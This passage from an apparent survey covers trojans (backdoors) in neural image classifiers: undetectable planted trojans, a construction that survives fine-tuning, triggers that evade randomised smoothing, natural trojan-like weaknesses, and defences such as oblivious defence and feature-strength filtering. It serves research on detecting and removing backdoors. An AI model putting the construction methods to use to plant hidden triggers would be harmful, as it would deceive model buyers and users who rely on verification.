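A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a trojan could instead verify how the company trained it. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that someone ran a given program on given data, although they add a lot of computation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would not rule out a trojan in the cosine network, because the company runs the correct program on the correct data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The customer would have to supply those numbers or verify them too.

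Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a trojan either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and never changes under gradient descent. For example, a network could compute a value three times and use the median. A slight change to any one weight would affect only one of the three copies, so the median would stay the same and the gradient would be zero. The trojan would survive fine-tuning, though a customer might become suspicious when the network didn't learn.

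A third option is randomised smoothing, which works even on a model that an attacker built, as long as the noise is large compared with the trigger's change to the input. This is hard to achieve for images. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels can change 27 colour values by up to 1 each, the full range, which gives a maximum ℓ2 distance of √27, or about 5.2. The earlier smoothing example protected a radius of only about 0.64. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can also design a trigger that still works despite the noise.

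*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows how to use known structure in the correct answers to remove a trojan's effect without looking for the trojan. For example, if the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of running the model on x, the customer can pick a random r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. With a suitable choice of r, each of these inputs looks random, so a trigger in x no longer reaches the model intact. If the model is right on most random inputs, repeating this with different values of r gives a reliable answer.

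Their proofs apply when the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or has another special mathematical structure. A photograph's label is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and adding random numbers to a photograph usually makes it unrecognisable to any classifier. The method therefore shows that some undetectable trojans can be removed, but buyers of image classifiers cannot yet use it to remove one.

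## Trojan-like weaknesses in models that nobody tampered with

A network can have a weakness that works like a trojan even though nobody planted it. For example, one small patch may make a network trained on clean data label almost any picture "bird". Such weaknesses cause false alarms when defenders look for real trojans, and attackers can exploit them without altering the training data.

### Four attacks compared

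| | Adversarial example | Universal perturbation | Patch | Trojan trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the pattern | A calculation on the model or a surrogate | The same, over many pictures | The same, within one region | The attacker, who can choose almost anything |
| Does it depend on the picture? | Yes | No | No | Usually not |
| Does it need a changed model? | No | No | No | Yes |

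Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider an ordinary trojan a weaker attack than a patch, because it has the same effect but also requires the attacker to change the model. But a trojan's trigger can also be something that already occurs in some pictures, such as a car in a rare colour, and then the attacker doesn't have to alter the input.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, add that triggered pictures lie farther from the decision boundary than adversarial examples do. One fixed trigger has to work on every picture, so it moves most of them well past the boundary. If a defender makes small random changes to the network's weights, adversarial examples tend to change label first. Under larger changes, ordinary pictures change label too, while triggered ones tend to keep theirs. This contrast fits attacks that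 look for the smallest change to a picture, such as DeepFool, better than PGD.

A planted trigger can also be smaller than a natural adversarial perturbation. In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger needs a change of roughly d raised to a small power, where d is the number of input values, compared with √d for natural adversarial examples. With 3,072 input values and a power of 0.1, that is about 2 compared with 55, ignoring constant factors.

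### Natural trojans in 56 models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a trojan-like weakness by four properties.

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Some transformation of the input makes the model output a chosen wrong label.
- The same transformation works on most inputs, or on most inputs of one class.
- People would still give the altered input its original label.

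A planted trojan has all four. A natural trojan has them too, but in a model that someone trained honestly on clean data.

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 such models, 40 of which classify images. They took 11 kinds of planted image trigger from earlier papers and searched the models for a natural version of each, no larger than the planted one. The search resembles trigger inversion but also covers changes to the whole picture, such as colour filters. It found 315 weaknesses, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65, all of them patches.

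The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the triggers on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using the most successful target class tried for each network.

| Trigger | Average | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 99.95 | 99.86 | 100 |
| Faint pattern generated for each picture | 95.53 | 73.45 | 99.60 |
| Small patch | 88.31 | 75.89 | 95.54 |
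| Blended pattern | 86.39 | 61.34 | 99.91 |
| Colour filter | 67.99 | 29.51 | 94.41 |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 31.50 | 18.90 | 46.38 |

These rates include pictures that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would still score about 10%. The first row is weak evidence of a trojan, because a picture that is half aeroplane and half car has no clear correct label. The warp hardly worked, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural counterpart.

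The patches are more convincing. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet put 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures in one class. The planted trigger the researchers compared it with covered 4.6%. However, they computed the patch from the network's weights to work on most pictures, as Brown and colleagues had done with their toaster sticker, so "natural trojan" is largely a new name for a known attack when it refers to patches.

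The weaknesses seem to come mostly from the data. Triggers computed on three CIFAR-10 networks together usually worked more than 70% of the time on five other networks trained on the same pictures. One would expect this if the networks had learned the same useful but fragile patterns.

Defences against planted trojans did poorly on these weaknesses. STRIP, which blends pictures to expose a trigger, caught most uses of a natural patch on only 3 of 20 ImageNet networks. Fine-pruning hardly removed the weaknesses, because the neurons involved also help classify ordinary pictures. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with freshly computed patches lowered the patch success rate from 95% to 27% and reduced clean accuracy by two points. But the same retraining lowered the success rate of one style-based trigger from 90% to only 73%, so each kind of trigger may need its own retraining.

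### Clean models that detectors flagged

TrojAI's testers started instead with false alarms. They picked out clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models met this standard.

Reese and colleagues then compared these models' settings with those of the other clean models. In the fourth round, the only significant difference was that the misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training. The same tendency appeared in some other rounds. This result is awkward because the testers had used adversarial training partly to prevent false alarms. Its cause is unknown.

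They also computed patches for the road-sign classifiers of the eleventh round, both clean and trojaned. The patches that most resembled the planted polygons covered 5% to 15% of the sign. On trojaned models, some of these patches worked more than 80% of the time. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these highly successful patches produced the trigger's own target label, in effect rediscovering the trojan.

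After Reese and colleagues set aside patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models looked alike, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time. The sentence giving the 80% limit appears to be missing a "not", but the rest of the analysis supports this reading. Planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time. The researchers therefore treat planted triggers as a different kind of attack, although they find some of the natural patches' success rates worrying.

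This is less alarming than what Tao and colleagues found, but the tests differed. Tao and colleagues reported results for the best target class for each network, while TrojAI chose the class to attack at random and usually reported the median of five attempts. TrojAI's networks had also undergone adversarial training.

In a third analysis, Reese and colleagues look for weaknesses that need no computed pattern. They describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An adversary could build a soccer field on a military base to disguise it as a school. To find such cues, they compare a model's error rates on pictures of one class with and without some attribute, and divide the difference by its expected random variation.

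In a test on satellite photographs, accuracy on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times, with a score of 14.3 standard deviations. This window was the most extreme of many tried, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a score that large. The method assumes that the attributes are independent of each other. If the satellite passed over particular countries at that hour, the difference could be due to the bases there rather than the time of day.

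### A model that calls everything on grass a cow

Reese and colleagues also mention models that learn to associate cows with grass. An extreme case would be a model that labels every animal on grass a cow and classifies all other pictures correctly. If a tenth of the test pictures show cows, and 2% of the other animals stand on grass, the model is wrong on 2% of the remaining 90%, so its clean accuracy is 98.2%. If an attacker puts grass behind a horse, the model always labels it a cow, while people still see a horse. The model therefore meets both conditions for a trojan.

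Apart from intent, one difference from a trojan is that this model makes mistakes on ordinary pictures. All its errors involve grass, so a tester who sorted them by background would find the rule. Someone planting a trojan normally picks a trigger that the test pictures lack. But some triggers, such as a rare car colour, can also occur in test pictures, so the difference is one of degree.

Grass is also real evidence of a cow. If 90% of the cows stand on grass, five out of six animals on grass are cows, so "cow" is a good guess for an animal on grass. A yellow square is evidence of a bird only in the poisoned data. This difference is more fundamental, but checking it requires knowledge of the world beyond the training set.

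Secrecy and reliability are less useful for telling planted triggers from natural ones. Anyone might guess that grass matters, whereas only the attacker knows a planted trigger at first. But a defender can sometimes reconstruct the planted trigger. Planted triggers are usually more reliable than natural ones, but grass works every time in this example.

The origin of the weakness hardly matters to a user who wants to know whether an attacker could fool the model, but it matters a great deal to a user deciding whether to trust the supplier. A user making that decision needs to know how the model was made.

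### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they added a hat. ImageNet also has a trigger that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network label it "tennis ball".

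An attacker could add hats to some of the cats in a data set, but identical pictures could come from owners who dressed their cats in hats before photographing them. A program that sees only the pictures and labels must give the same verdict on whether the data was tampered with in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A defender can avoid this by using other information, such as who uploaded each picture. The pasted hats also did not look fully realistic, though Khaddaj and colleagues expect better editing could fix that.

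Every defence that works from the data alone therefore relies on an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in earlier work.

- **Triggered pictures have unusual features inside the network.** Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on this, and they fail if an attacker makes the features overlap.
- **The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch.** Neural Cleanse depends on this. A hat can be large and still look innocent.
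- **Poisoned pictures do not help the network classify clean ones.** This is plausible for a truck labelled "bird", but a stamped bird with its correct label may still teach the network about birds. In tests, a defence based on this assumption did well in three of four clean-label settings, where networks still classified 82% to 86% of triggered pictures correctly. In the fourth, the figure was 71%.
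- **The features needed for good accuracy are more common than the poison.** One defence trains many networks on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. If 150 of 250 networks vote "cat" and 100 vote "dog", an attacker has to change at least 25 votes, and each poisoned picture affects only one network. But with CIFAR-10, each network would learn from only 200 pictures and miss many rare but useful features.

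Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average margin for the assigned label on pictures with the feature, when exactly k training pictures have it. A strong feature is one for which an extra example makes a large difference. If some other feature were stronger than the planted trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

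To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and calculated how much each training picture affected the output for every other. Their program looked for groups of pictures that strongly supported each other's labels and removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data, or a fifth in one setting with more poison. New networks trained on the rest correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered pictures in all eight settings, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

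The assumption failed at first in one setting, where 5% of the pictures were poisoned. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 triggered pictures, so the networks had already learned the trigger and one more example made no difference. The measured strength was almost zero, even though the attack worked very well. Using random subsets of 30% of the data fixed this. A successful attack implies that s(k) is large for some k, but a defender may measure it at a different k.

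The method also can't show that anyone tampered with the data. Every data set has a strongest feature, and the program removes a tenth of the pictures even if nobody has altered any of them. From the cow model's training set, it might remove pictures of cows on grass, which could improve the model.

### Adversarial examples of a trojaned network

A planted trojan can change a network's adversarial examples. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on clean and trojaned CIFAR-10 networks. On a clean network, the wrong labels were spread evenly, so each would get about 11%. On networks trojaned with WaNet, at least 40% of the adversarial examples received the trojan's target label.

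These adversarial examples also had features similar to those of triggered pictures. The average distance between the two sets of features was 15.85 when the adversarial examples came from a network trojaned with WaNet, compared with 48.13 when they came from a clean network.

Linear classifiers offer a possible explanation. Adding a trigger P raises the score of the target class t relative to another class j by (wₜ − wⱼ)·P. This increase has to be large for the trojan to work. The best ℓ2 attack from j towards t moves the picture along wₜ − wⱼ, so it moves partly in the direction of P. Mu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models under certain assumptions.

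They used the similarity to erase trojans without knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned each network on its own adversarial examples with the correct labels, then on clean pictures. With a set of trusted clean pictures about 5% the size of the training set, they reduced the success rates of five kinds of trojan on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to between 0.46% and 1.39%, while clean accuracy stayed above 93%.

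A second version needs no trusted pictures. It repairs the network using a random sample of the poisoned data, then keeps the pictures on which the repaired and original networks agree most. It repeats the process with these cleaner pictures. This version worked about as well on four of the trojans but left BadNets with a success rate of 11.3%.

The link between adversarial attacks and trojans may not be general, because in Abad and colleagues' tests untargeted PGD produced the trojan's target label less often than most other labels. Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each trojan, which may explain some of the disagreement. The trojans' low success rates after their repair, as after other repairs, apply only to the original triggers.

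### Adversarial training and the type of trigger

Adversarial training often does not stop an attacker from planting a trojan, even if it can erase one that is already there. TrojAI's road-sign classifiers were trained with adversarial training of varying strength, and the planted triggers still worked almost every time.

The two results are compatible, partly because the training took place at different stages. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned networks after the attack, mostly on pictures without the trigger. During adversarial training on poisoned data, the network keeps learning the attacker's rule from the stamped pictures.

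The size of the trigger should matter as well, with adversarial training making faint triggers harder to plant but leaving bold ones usable. Suppose a faint blended trigger raises a colour value by 5 steps out of 255, and adversarial training allows changes of up to 8. The training attack can cancel the trigger and even reverse it, so the network cannot rely on it. If a bright sticker raises the value by 200 steps, the attack can only reduce that to 192.

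Adversarial training might even make bold triggers easier to plant when the labels are correct, because it alters every picture in much the way that Turner and colleagues altered their birds to make the network rely on the trigger. This is a prediction from how the methods work, since none of these experiments trained the same network on the same poisoned pictures with and without adversarial training.

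Tao and colleagues tested for natural trojans in five ImageNet networks, each trained to resist ℓ2 changes up to a different size, called the budget. On networks trained with small budgets, patches no larger than those used in planted trojans worked more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5, the patch had to be much larger, but clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% after ordinary training. Results were less predictable for triggers that change the picture's style, which succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 3.
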